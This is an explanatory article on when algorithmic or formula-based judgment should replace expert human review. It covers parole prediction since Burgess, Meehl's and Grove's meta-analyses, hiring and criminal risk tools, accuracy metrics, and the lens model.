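# When Should AI Judgment Replace Expert Human Review in High-Stakes Assessment?

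## What does it mean for AI judgment to replace expert review?

In expert review, a trained person assesses a case before anyone acts on it, as when a radiologist reads a scan or a parole board reviews a prisoner's file. Algorithms can now make many of the same assessments, and in some settings they do so with no expert involved. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts with statistical formulas on tasks from predicting crime to diagnosing illness, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Current AI systems can handle a wider range of tasks because they can process images and free text that the older formulas could not use.

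### The parole study of 1928

The earliest comparison of informal and formal prediction that Grove and Meehl (1996) knew of, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, came out of a scandal in Illinois. In 1926 prisoners there killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts, according to Stevenson and Cox (2026) in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. One member, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, studied which men succeed on parole.

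Burgess sorted the records of paroled men by 21 factors, such as type of offense, age, work record and father's nationality. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess gave a man one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group with a lower violation rate than the men as a whole. He then added up the points, so every factor had equal weight. The score table that Schuessler reprints covers 1,000 men. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

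Prison psychiatrists had also rated men up for parole as likely to violate, unlikely to violate, or uncertain. The published accounts agree on how well two of the psychiatrists did but disagree about the formula. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that 86% of the formula's predicted successes and 51% of its predicted violations came true. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave 76% and 69% in a 1954 book excerpted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Schuessler's table yields both pairs, because Recht's figures count a man as a likely success at ten points or more, and Meehl's at seven or more.

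| Who predicted | Predicted successes that came true | Predicted violations that came true | Men left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | some, number unknown |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | some, number unknown |
| Formula, success from 10 points | 86% | 51% | none |
| Formula, success from 7 points | 76% | 69% | none |
| Formula, 7 to 9 points left uncertain | 86% | 69% | 287 of 1,000 |

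A psychiatrist could answer "uncertain" on the hard cases, while the formula gave a prediction for every man. Grove and Meehl later excluded comparisons of this type from their review, because a clinician who wins one may only have skipped the difficult patients. The bottom row of the table, calculated from Schuessler's counts, shows how the formula does when it makes no prediction for the 287 men with seven to nine points. It then beats both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction.

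This is still weaker evidence than it looks. By Schuessler's account, Burgess scored the same men whose records he had used to assign the points, which inflates the formula's accuracy. Grove and Meehl considered the effect negligible in so large a sample with equal weights, though they also believed that expert opinion, not the violation rates, had decided which answers were favorable. The gain over using no formula was also small. In the reprinted table, 715 of the 1,000 men kept their parole, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 715 times. The formula was right 722 times with the cutoff at ten points and 757 times with it at seven. Such tables also became less accurate over time. Schuessler describes a check of a later Illinois table against men paroled in 1939 and 1940, which found violation rates well below the predicted ones at every score.

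### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, covered about twenty studies, including Burgess's, and its distinctions still organize the subject. In expert judgment, which Meehl called clinical, a trained person combines the facts in their head without a fixed rule. Mechanical judgment combines them by a fixed procedure that any person or computer could repeat with the same result. Burgess's sum is mechanical, and so is a trained AI model that turns a file into a risk score.

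The line between the two depends on how information is combined, not who gathered it, so a formula can take an expert's impressions as its inputs. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) summarizes Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula applied to the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. So the experts were seeing something useful on the slides and losing it when they combined what they saw into an overall rating.

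The formula in this study needed pathologists' observations as input, so a hospital could not have used it to replace its pathologists. For most of the twentieth century, formulas usually replaced only the expert's calculation, and experts still had to make the observations. AI has changed this, since a model can now read the slide or the case notes directly. Recht makes this point about health records, which language models can process without anyone first putting them into a table. Meehl also limited his claim about formulas to questions with a short list of possible answers and a fixed body of data, and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

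Within those limits, Meehl had a strict rule that the expert and the formula must have the same data, which later writers call information parity. If a doctor sees more than the formula does and predicts better, the doctor may be better at combining facts or may only have had more of them. If the doctor sees more and still predicts worse, a lack of information cannot explain the loss. A test with unequal information is therefore informative only when the side with less information wins. Dawes and colleagues give the example of APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive-care patients. It predicted less well than a specialist who had taken the patients' histories and examined them as well as reading their test results. Because the specialist had more information, the result cannot show which of the two was better at combining it.

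Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the formula had all the clinician's information plus more. That gap mattered little when formulas used a handful of variables, but it matters more now that a model may have a patient's whole record while the doctor has ten minutes to read it. Requiring both to use the same data also leaves open how to handle the rare decisive fact that only the expert notices. Meehl's example was a man who usually sees a film on Fridays but can't go because he has broken his leg.

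### Four ways to divide the work

An institution that has both an expert and an algorithm can arrange them in four ways, and "using AI" may refer to any of the last three. For a parole board they would look like this:

- Expert alone: the board reads the file and decides.
- Expert advised by AI: the board sees the algorithm's score next to the file, and still decides every case.
- AI with deferral: the algorithm settles the cases that meet some rule, such as a very low risk, and sends the others to the board.
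- AI alone: the algorithm settles every case.

Replacement means AI with deferral or AI alone, because in both, some people get a verdict without an expert looking at their case. Burgess's formula did not replace expert review in this sense. Illinois introduced it in 1933 and prisons there used versions of it for decades, but Stevenson and Cox describe it as helping the people who made parole decisions, not replacing them.

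Deferral also has a long history. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found that a simple cut-off on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants the graduate admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. He and the other psychologists there decided to screen by formula, but Dawes first tested the rule on the following year's applicants. He told the rest of the committee that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly included applicants who had failed it but had some other strength. Dawes and colleagues report that nobody on the committee noticed, and that none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a real chance of admission. Under the screen the department later used, the formula alone rejected applicants below the cut-off, and the committee judged the rest.

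### How to measure who is right

Studies that compare experts with algorithms report several different scores, and one side can win on one score and lose on another. An example with ten invented parolees can define all of these scores. An algorithm estimates each man's risk of violating parole and predicts a violation when the risk is above 50%. An expert reads the same files and predicts whether each man will violate parole. The second column gives the ground truth, the correct answer for both.

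| Parolee | Violated parole? | Algorithm's risk | Algorithm predicts | Expert predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90% | violation | violation |
| B | yes | 80% | violation | success |
| C | no | 70% | violation | violation |
| D | yes | 60% | violation | violation |
| E | no | 40% | success | violation |
| F | yes | 20% | success | violation |
| G, H, I, J | no (all four) | 10% each | success | success |

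The hit rate is the share of predictions that came true, which was 8 of 10 for the algorithm and 7 of 10 for the expert. Burgess's percentages are hit rates calculated separately for each kind of prediction. Calculated that way, the algorithm's hit rate for predicted violations is 3 of 4. A false positive is a predicted violation that did not happen, such as C. A false negative is a violation the predictor missed, such as F for the algorithm and B for the expert.

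Sensitivity is the share of violators whom the predictor caught, and the algorithm and the expert each caught 3 of 4. Specificity is the share of non-violators whom the predictor cleared. The algorithm cleared 5 of 6 and the expert cleared 4 of 6. In cancer screening, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy people told they are healthy.

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the cut-off. If the algorithm predicts a violation at any risk of 15% or more, it also catches F, which raises its sensitivity to 4 of 4, but it wrongly flags E, which lowers its specificity to 4 of 6. The changes can be large. With the cut-off at ten points, the Burgess formula catches 71% of violators and clears 73% of the others. At seven points, it catches 27% and clears 95%. Choosing the correct cut-off requires deciding how bad each type of mistake is.

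The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every cut-off at once by plotting sensitivity against the share of non-violators wrongly flagged. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked violator has a higher risk score than a randomly picked non-violator. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The ten parolees form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the algorithm ranks 21 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. The Burgess score reaches about 0.79 on the reprinted table, if men in the same band count as ties. An expert who only says yes or no has a single point instead of a curve, so the natural comparison is to set the algorithm to the expert's specificity and see which has the higher sensitivity. Here the algorithm does, catching all 4 violators while the expert catches 3.

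Older studies mostly report the correlation between prediction and outcome, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. For the ten parolees it is 0.60. Real correlations can be far lower. In a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues cite, no interviewer's ratings had a correlation with outcomes above 0.06, while the correlation for a three-factor formula was 0.22.

None of these scores measures calibration, which is whether a stated risk of 20% means one in five. The algorithm's four highest risks average 75%, and three of those four men violated parole. The other six average about 17%, and one of them did. If every risk in the table were halved, the ranking would stay the same, so the AUC and the correlation would not change, but a board that took the halved numbers at face value would release far too many violators.

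The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. The algorithm scores 0.154. Someone who gave all ten men the average risk of 40% would score 0.24, and the halved risks score about 0.21. The difference is squared so that forecasters do best by stating the true rate. If a fraction q of some group will violate parole, a forecaster who says p for everyone in it can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Recht and statisticians generally call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

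### Three questions that arguments run together

People who argue about replacing experts tend to mix up three questions: who is more accurate, whether a human check adds anything, and who should decide. Scores like those above measure only accuracy. Nearly all the research since Burgess is also about accuracy, and only eight of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl collected clearly favored the expert.

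The invented parolees show why a less accurate expert might still be worth keeping as a check. The expert and the algorithm disagree about B, E and F. The algorithm is right about B and E, and the expert is right about F. If the expert reviewed the algorithm's predictions and overruled only the one about F, 9 of 10 would be correct, better than either alone, but overruling it at every disagreement would lower the total to 7. So the value of the check depends on whether the expert can tell which predictions to overrule, and comparing the two working separately does not measure that.

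A score cannot settle who ought to decide. The factors in Burgess's parole formula included the father's nationality and a "social type" such as hobo or gangster, and Stevenson and Cox note that almost all of them were fixed by the time of sentencing, so a prisoner could do little inside to improve his score. Someone may accept that these factors predict violations and still deny that a state may hold a man longer because of them. Recht adds that a judge or a doctor often weighs benefits that the scoring leaves out, and that the person whose case it is cares about that case, not the average. But the parole officials whose discretion the formula would have narrowed had been selling it, and Burgess thought a published count of 21 factors would be fairer and less political as well as more accurate.

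## What have seventy years of comparisons found?

Meehl's 1954 book turned scattered comparisons like Burgess's into a single research question, and reviewers have been collecting such comparisons ever since. In every large collection, mechanical judgment matches or outperforms expert judgment overall. The size of the advantage varies a lot by task, and some of the studies have flaws that bias the results in the formula's favor.

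### Meehl's twenty studies

Grove and Meehl describe two of the studies that were in print when Meehl wrote. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from how long the psychosis had lasted to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment after reading earlier work. The hospital's psychiatrists gave their prognosis at a conference before treatment began. Across 343 patients and five possible outcomes, the scale was right for 81% and the psychiatrists for 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for everybody would have been right for 41%. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which Grove and Meehl suspect raised the psychiatrists' score.

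The other study, by Sarbin in 1943, gave the experts far more information. College counselors predicted the grades of incoming freshmen, and so did an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about matters such as siblings and hobbies, and an interview with each student. They predicted grades about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

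Meehl found about twenty studies of this type and judged that clinicians did better in one of them. A critic later showed that this study's statistics were inflated, so Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. Meehl's book alarmed clinical psychologists and prompted many new comparisons. Reviewers, including Jack Sawyer in 1966, tallied the results. According to Grove and Meehl, clinicians and formulas tied in about two-fifths of the studies from that period, and the formula did clearly better in the rest.

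### Grove's 136 studies

The most comprehensive review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that Grove and Meehl previewed in 1996 and Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000. The team looked for every English-language study since the 1920s that predicted something about health or human behavior and tested at least one human and one mechanical procedure. They excluded studies in which the two sides predicted for different people, no accuracy figures were given, or each side had facts the other lacked. They kept studies in which the clinician had all the formula's information and more, as was the case in most of them. This left 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole to corporate bankruptcy. The human judges ranged from complete novices to medical specialists.

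Those studies contained 617 comparisons, because many of them tested several formulas against several judges. Counting every comparison would have given a few studies too much weight. A 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg, for instance, tested a very large number of ways to combine scores from one personality test. So the team used one number from each study, the median difference between expert and formula.

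They also needed a common scale, since some studies reported hit rates and others correlations. They converted each hit rate *p* to arcsin √*p* and each correlation *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), and subtracted the expert's figure from the formula's. A difference of at least 0.1 counted as a win. Grove and Meehl translate this as a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. For hit rates in the middle of the range, the cut-off is nine or ten points. The five-point cut-off given in some later accounts is right only when accuracy is around 90%.

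By this rule, 63 studies favored the formula, 65 found the two about equal, and 8 favored the expert. (The 1996 preview has 64, 64 and 8.) On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. In other versions of the analysis, the formula clearly won in 33% to 47% of studies.

This is unlikely to be luck. If experts and formulas were equally good, the 71 studies with a clear winner should split roughly in half, and a split as uneven as 63 to 8 would come up less than once in a billion tries. The ties are harder to interpret. Grove and Meehl would credit them to the formula because formulas usually cost less, which is reasonable where cost is the only other difference. But the ties are the largest of the three groups, and the cut-off is so wide that an expert could be eight points better than the formula and still be counted as tied.

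A main aim of Grove and Meehl's project was to find the areas where experts win, but the eight exceptions have no field or profession in common. In seven of them the clinicians had more data than the formula, so by Meehl's rule those wins can't show that the experts were better at combining facts, which leaves one study in 136. The seven still matter to an institution deciding whether to replace its experts, because experts may also have more information than the formula in practice. But the experts had extra information in most of the other studies as well, and it rarely put them ahead.

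Grove's team also checked which features of a study changed the result:

- Experience made little or no difference to how clinicians did against the formula, and neither did years of professional training.
- Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.
- Formulas with fitted weights did better than simple sums.
- Formulas that let one factor change the effect of another did only about two points of hit rate better than plain ones, once Goldberg's study was set aside.

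The interview result is the most surprising, because interviews seem to be where a human has the most to offer. Sarbin's counselors, for example, interviewed every student and predicted no better than a two-line equation. Interviews may still contain useful information, but problems arise when the interviewer also combines it into a prediction, for reasons covered in the explanation of why formulas win.

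### Hiring and admissions

The next large review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a guide for forensic psychologists, the review found statistical methods 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate at predicting violence or crime. Both figures are close to Grove's, which is reassuring, but they aren't independent confirmation because the two teams drew on much the same published research.

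In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) studied a different field and measured the gap more clearly. They collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which assessors and a formula predicted how applicants would do at work or in school. Both used the same information, except that in some samples the assessors had more. The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

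| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula accounts for 19% of the variation in job performance and the experts for 8% (these are the squared correlations), even though the experts knew the jobs and the organizations. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting people combine the scores. In the last row the formula has almost no lead, though the expert figure rests on only 161 students.

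A regression formula will do worse on new applicants than on the sample used to set its weights, because the weights fit that sample's chance patterns as well as its real ones. Comparing the formula with experts on that same sample therefore gives it an unfair advantage. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this drop in accuracy, known as shrinkage. Under their strictest correction, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts never did better than the formula.

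In eight of the 25 samples on their list, the formula gave every score the same weight, so its weights couldn't be overfitted. The formula still did better than the experts in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17 in correlation. In one of them, a 1988 study of job performance with 141 people, adding up assessment center scores had a correlation of 0.28, against 0.16 for the assessors' group judgment. So overfitting may explain part of the formula's lead in the table, but it can't explain all of it.

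Experts did better in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted success better than test scores and grades did (0.74 versus 0.54).

### Predicting crime

In criminal justice, psychologists had treated the question as settled by the 1990s. By 2010 researchers had developed more than 400 tools for assessing a person's risk of offending, and prisons, courts and hospitals in many countries were using them. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for this consensus. They found nine systematic reviews comparing the tools with unstructured judgment, the criminal justice version of expert judgment, and all nine concluded that the tools were better.

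None of the nine reviews had compared tools and judgment directly. They took the accuracy of each from a different set of studies, so a difference between the methods could have come from differences between the people assessed. The reviews drew on 46 studies of unstructured judgment, two-thirds of them from the 1980s or earlier. Viljoen and colleagues rated 89% of the 46 as having a high risk of bias. Many used a decision, such as whether a hospital released someone, in place of an actual prediction of whether that person was dangerous. The law can require a hospital to release a patient it thinks is dangerous, and such a study would count that as a failed prediction of safety.

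The evidence on unstructured judgment was out of date because researchers had nearly stopped studying it once they decided it was poor, though they kept testing tools. The better studies of the 1990s also found clinicians to be more accurate than the early literature had suggested. One reanalysis from 1994 concluded that they could tell violent from nonviolent patients with modest accuracy, better than chance. The formulas in those studies were still more accurate than the clinicians.

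Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, registered their plan in advance and included only studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment. They found 31 such studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. This advantage held after accounting for the studies' risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

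This is probably the best single piece of evidence on whether judgment or tools do better, because the group first looked for flaws in the earlier literature and designed the study with them in mind. The group had little reason to favor either, although the 2021 paper discloses that Viljoen is an author of one tool for adolescents.

### Who tests the tools

Such a disclosure is rare. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) collected 83 studies of the nine most widely used risk tools, covering 30,165 people, and asked whether a tool did better when its own designers ran the test. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in independent ones. If a tool flags half the people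 who won't offend, it would catch 86% of those who will at the first ratio and 75% at the second.

Twenty-five of the studies had an author who had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked for such statements.

The result is less solid than it is often made to sound. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The effect fell to borderline significance when Singh and colleagues adjusted for type of offense and the age and ethnicity of the sample, and it disappeared when they grouped medium-risk people with low-risk people instead of high-risk ones. Designers may also get better results for legitimate reasons, such as training their raters better or testing on the kind of people the tool was meant for. But Singh and colleagues found no sign that study quality, including rater training, explained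 the gap.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about authorship bias, the tendency for tools to perform better in studies by their designers. One review found this effect for three tools, with a correlation of 0.37 in the designers' studies and 0.28 in the others. Two other analyses found no effect, but tool designers were involved in both. Three researchers who had helped design two of the three tools conducted the first, a reanalysis of the evidence. The second was a master's thesis whose supervisors had designed a different set of tools.

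Later reviews by some of the same researchers had similar findings. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues examined 11 tools and found that accuracy was typically higher in small studies and in studies with a developer among the authors. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Two of the 11 tools had no eligible validation study, and two others had been tested only by their developers.

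Calibration was even less well documented. Only two of the 36 studies reported it, both for a tool called Static-99, which predicts sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many repeat offenders as there turned out to be, so a judge who took its percentages at face value would have overestimated the group's risk.

*Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) found that tools used by police officers had poor to moderate accuracy across 29 studies and 256,125 people. Results were weakest for violence between partners, with an AUC of 0.64. Burghart's summary of the study, *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (2025), adds that independent tests gave substantially lower figures than the developers' own tests.

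All of this bias favors the formula, so the published averages probably overstate its lead, though it is hard to say by how much. An institution choosing between its own experts and a particular product should heavily discount the vendor's figures and ask for an independent test, ideally on people like those it assesses.

### Were the experts at their best?

Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued with Meehl for decades, thought the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. In a 1958 article he distinguished "naive" clinical prediction, in which a clinician looks over whatever is in the file and guesses, from a "sophisticated" kind, in which the clinician first studies what the outcome depends on and which measures predict it, and only then weighs the individual case. Holt complained that reviewers had compared well-prepared formulas with unprepared clinicians, often on tasks that were not part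 of a clinician's work, such as predicting grades.

Grove's meta-analysis addresses part of this. Experienced and highly trained judges did not close the gap, and the studies covered many kinds of task, including diagnoses and prognoses that clinicians make every day. Grove and Meehl also reply to the milder objection that practitioners "use both" methods. They write that a scientist can draw on case studies and statistics while looking for ideas, but someone with a file of facts about one applicant has to combine those facts by one method or the other.

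The reply doesn't reach Holt's main point, which is about preparation. The best test of that came later, from a type of risk tool that works much as he had proposed. With structured professional judgment, the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors that research has linked to violence, and then decides on a risk level without a formula. The evidence on how it compares with purely mechanical scoring is mixed:

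- Palo Alto University's guide, citing meta-analyses from 2011 and 2012, concludes that the two approaches are about equally accurate at predicting violence.
- In the independent studies that Singh and colleagues collected in 2013, structured judgment did better, with an odds ratio of 5.07 against 2.56.
- Among police tools, Burghart reports, the mechanical ones did better.
- For sexual offenders, a 2026 review titled *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* describes a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which mechanical scores came first, structured judgment second and unstructured judgment last.

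The same guide also relies on a survey of 113 studies to support structured judgment. That survey is the master's thesis whose supervisors had designed structured judgment tools.

Holt was at least partly right. Experts who work from a tested list of factors can come close to a formula and may sometimes match it, while experts without one mostly can't. This gives only limited support to expert review as it is usually practiced, because the list comes from the same statistical research that produces the formulas. Letting experts adjust a mechanical score based on their own impressions also seems to make it less accurate, as it tended to in the 118 studies of sexual offenders.

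### How far the averages reach

A formula can be more accurate than an expert and still be wrong about most of the people it flags as dangerous. According to Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review, an influential 1981 estimate held that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most one time in three, which did much to discredit them. Palo Alto University's guide reports that in a 2012 meta-analysis of 24,827 people, 41% of those whom violence risk tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offense. The gap between the two figures isn't large, though they come from different populations and can only be roughly compared. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, a 2023 critique, argues that simply calling modern tools more accurate than clinicians gives courts a misleadingly favorable picture. The tools are much better at identifying people who won't be violent. In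 the same meta-analysis, 91% of those classed as low risk did not commit a violent offense.

The lead also varies by field. In medicine, the few studies that have compared diagnostic checklists and scoring rules with doctors' judgment have rarely found the rules better. The two mostly differed in how readily they called a patient ill, so the choice between them depended on whether a missed case or a false alarm was worse.

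Seventy years of comparisons justify a presumption in favor of formulas when the task is to predict one of a few definite outcomes from a fixed set of facts, and there are past cases with known results to build the formula and others to test it. Anyone who wants an unaided expert to combine the facts instead should have to show evidence that the expert does it better. The presumption is strongest for hiring, admissions and forecasts of offending, where the comparisons are most direct. It covers only the step of combining the facts. A system that reads the scan or the interview transcript itself can make mistakes in the reading, a step the old formulas never attempted.

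It also concerns formulas as a class, whereas a hospital or a court buys one system. The fact that formulas usually win is little help in judging a particular model trained on one population and sold to another. Even among well-established sentencing tools, AUCs range from 0.57 to 0.75. Newer methods have had less testing. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 38 studies of 40 machine learning models. With more models than studies, few of the models can have had the repeated independent trials that exposed the weaknesses of the older tools.

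## Why does a simple formula often beat an expert, and when does the expert win?

An expert may rate the same file differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. Much of the formula's advantage comes from this consistency. Experts can make up the difference if they know something useful that the formula leaves out. The lens model equation from psychology combines the two effects, so it can be used to calculate how much extra knowledge an inconsistent expert needs to match the formula.

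### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured people as seeing the world through a lens of cues. A parole board can't observe whether a man will break his parole next year. It can observe his age, his record and his offense, and it has to judge the outcome through those. To study how well the board does this, a researcher fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts what the men went on to do, and the other predicts how the board rated them. Each formula is a weighted sum. The board's accuracy is then

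r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is how predictable the outcome is from the cues. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum.
- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G measures how well the expert weights the cues. It is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
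- C measures what the expert knows beyond the weighted cues. It is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. If the men whom an expert rates as riskier than their cues suggest really do turn out riskier than their cues suggest, C is positive.

The square roots limit how much that extra knowledge can matter. If the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, the first root would be zero and C could add nothing. Rs can understate consistency, because an expert who follows a stable but complicated rule will also get a low score. If the rule is a good one, the benefit appears in C.

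Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.8. This expert weights the cues nearly right but applies the weights unevenly. If C is zero, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. A formula that imitates the expert is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The formula uses only the expert's own policy, and it does better only because it applies that policy the same way every time.

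With these numbers the two square roots multiply to 0.43, so each 0.1 of C adds about 0.04 to the expert's accuracy.

| Who predicts | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Expert, C = 0 | 0.50 |
| Expert, C = 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Expert, C = 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Formula imitating the expert | 0.63 |
| Formula with the best possible weights | 0.70 |

The expert breaks even with the imitation when C is about 0.29. To beat the formula with the best weights, the expert needs a C of about 0.46, because that formula also corrects the expert's slightly wrong weights. The expert needs a much lower C when the recorded cues predict little. If Re were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the expert would overtake the imitation at a C of only 0.09, because the imitation would gain less from being consistent.

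### Imitations of experts, and random weights

The idea of building a formula from a judge's own judgments is older than Meehl's book. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later US Vice President, suggested using linear models to find out what was "on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists call the method bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg ran its best-known test in 1970, which Dawes (1979) describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Goldberg had 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and their later diagnoses of neurosis or psychosis, which were based on fuller information. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to predict the diagnoses from the scores, then fitted a formula to each psychologist's predictions. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases.

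Goldberg thought this worked because the formula kept the psychologist's sound principles and dropped the noise. Dawes and Corrigan tested that explanation in 1974 by building formulas with no psychologist in them. They decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome, then drew the size of its weight at random. They made 10,000 formulas for each of five prediction tasks. Dawes calls a weighted sum an "improper" linear model if its weights were not chosen to best fit the outcomes. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

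| Task | Judges | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
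| Value of ellipses under a secret rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the imitations, so Goldberg's explanation was only half right. The imitations removed noise, but the psychologists' particular weights seem to have added little beyond knowing whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. Equal weights beat the imitations in every row, and beat weights fitted to outcomes in three of the four possible comparisons.

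These studies are small, and some of the comparisons are fragile. The admissions committee's 0.19 in the fourth row is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The two middle rows cover the same 90 students. But a newer study of hiring also found that formulas usually beat experts. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel (2020) compared expert assessors with 10,000 randomly weighted formulas in each of three samples. Every formula beat the experts in two of the samples, and 77% did in the third.

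The weights matter so little because formulas that weight the same cues differently often make similar predictions. Take two unrelated cues, X and Y, measured on the same scale. If one formula counts X double and another counts Y double, their predictions have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with a formula that counts the cues equally. When the cues overlap, as test scores and grades do, the formulas agree even more closely. Fitted weights can therefore gain little over equal ones, and they also pick up chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, fitting becomes worthwhile at 15 to 20 past cases per cue.

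This also changes how to read G in the lens model. Even a G of 0.9 may mean only that the expert knows past convictions are a bad sign, not that the expert weighs the evidence precisely. Dawes and colleagues point out that any two weighted sums agree closely if their weights have the same signs.

People contribute mostly by choosing and preparing the variables. Dawes and Corrigan argue that someone who has picked the right variables has little left to do except add them up. Dawes gives the example of a study of 42 couples, in which each couple's score was how often they made love minus how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples had negative scores, but only two of the 30 happy couples did.

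A formula can do worse than the experts it imitates when its inputs are poorly prepared, as a study of bankruptcy shows. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which had failed within three years, and the officers classified 74% correctly. Formulas imitating the officers classified 72% correctly, the only published case Dawes knew of in which such formulas did worse than the people they imitated. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were badly skewed. After he rescaled them and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

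### How much experts know beyond the formula

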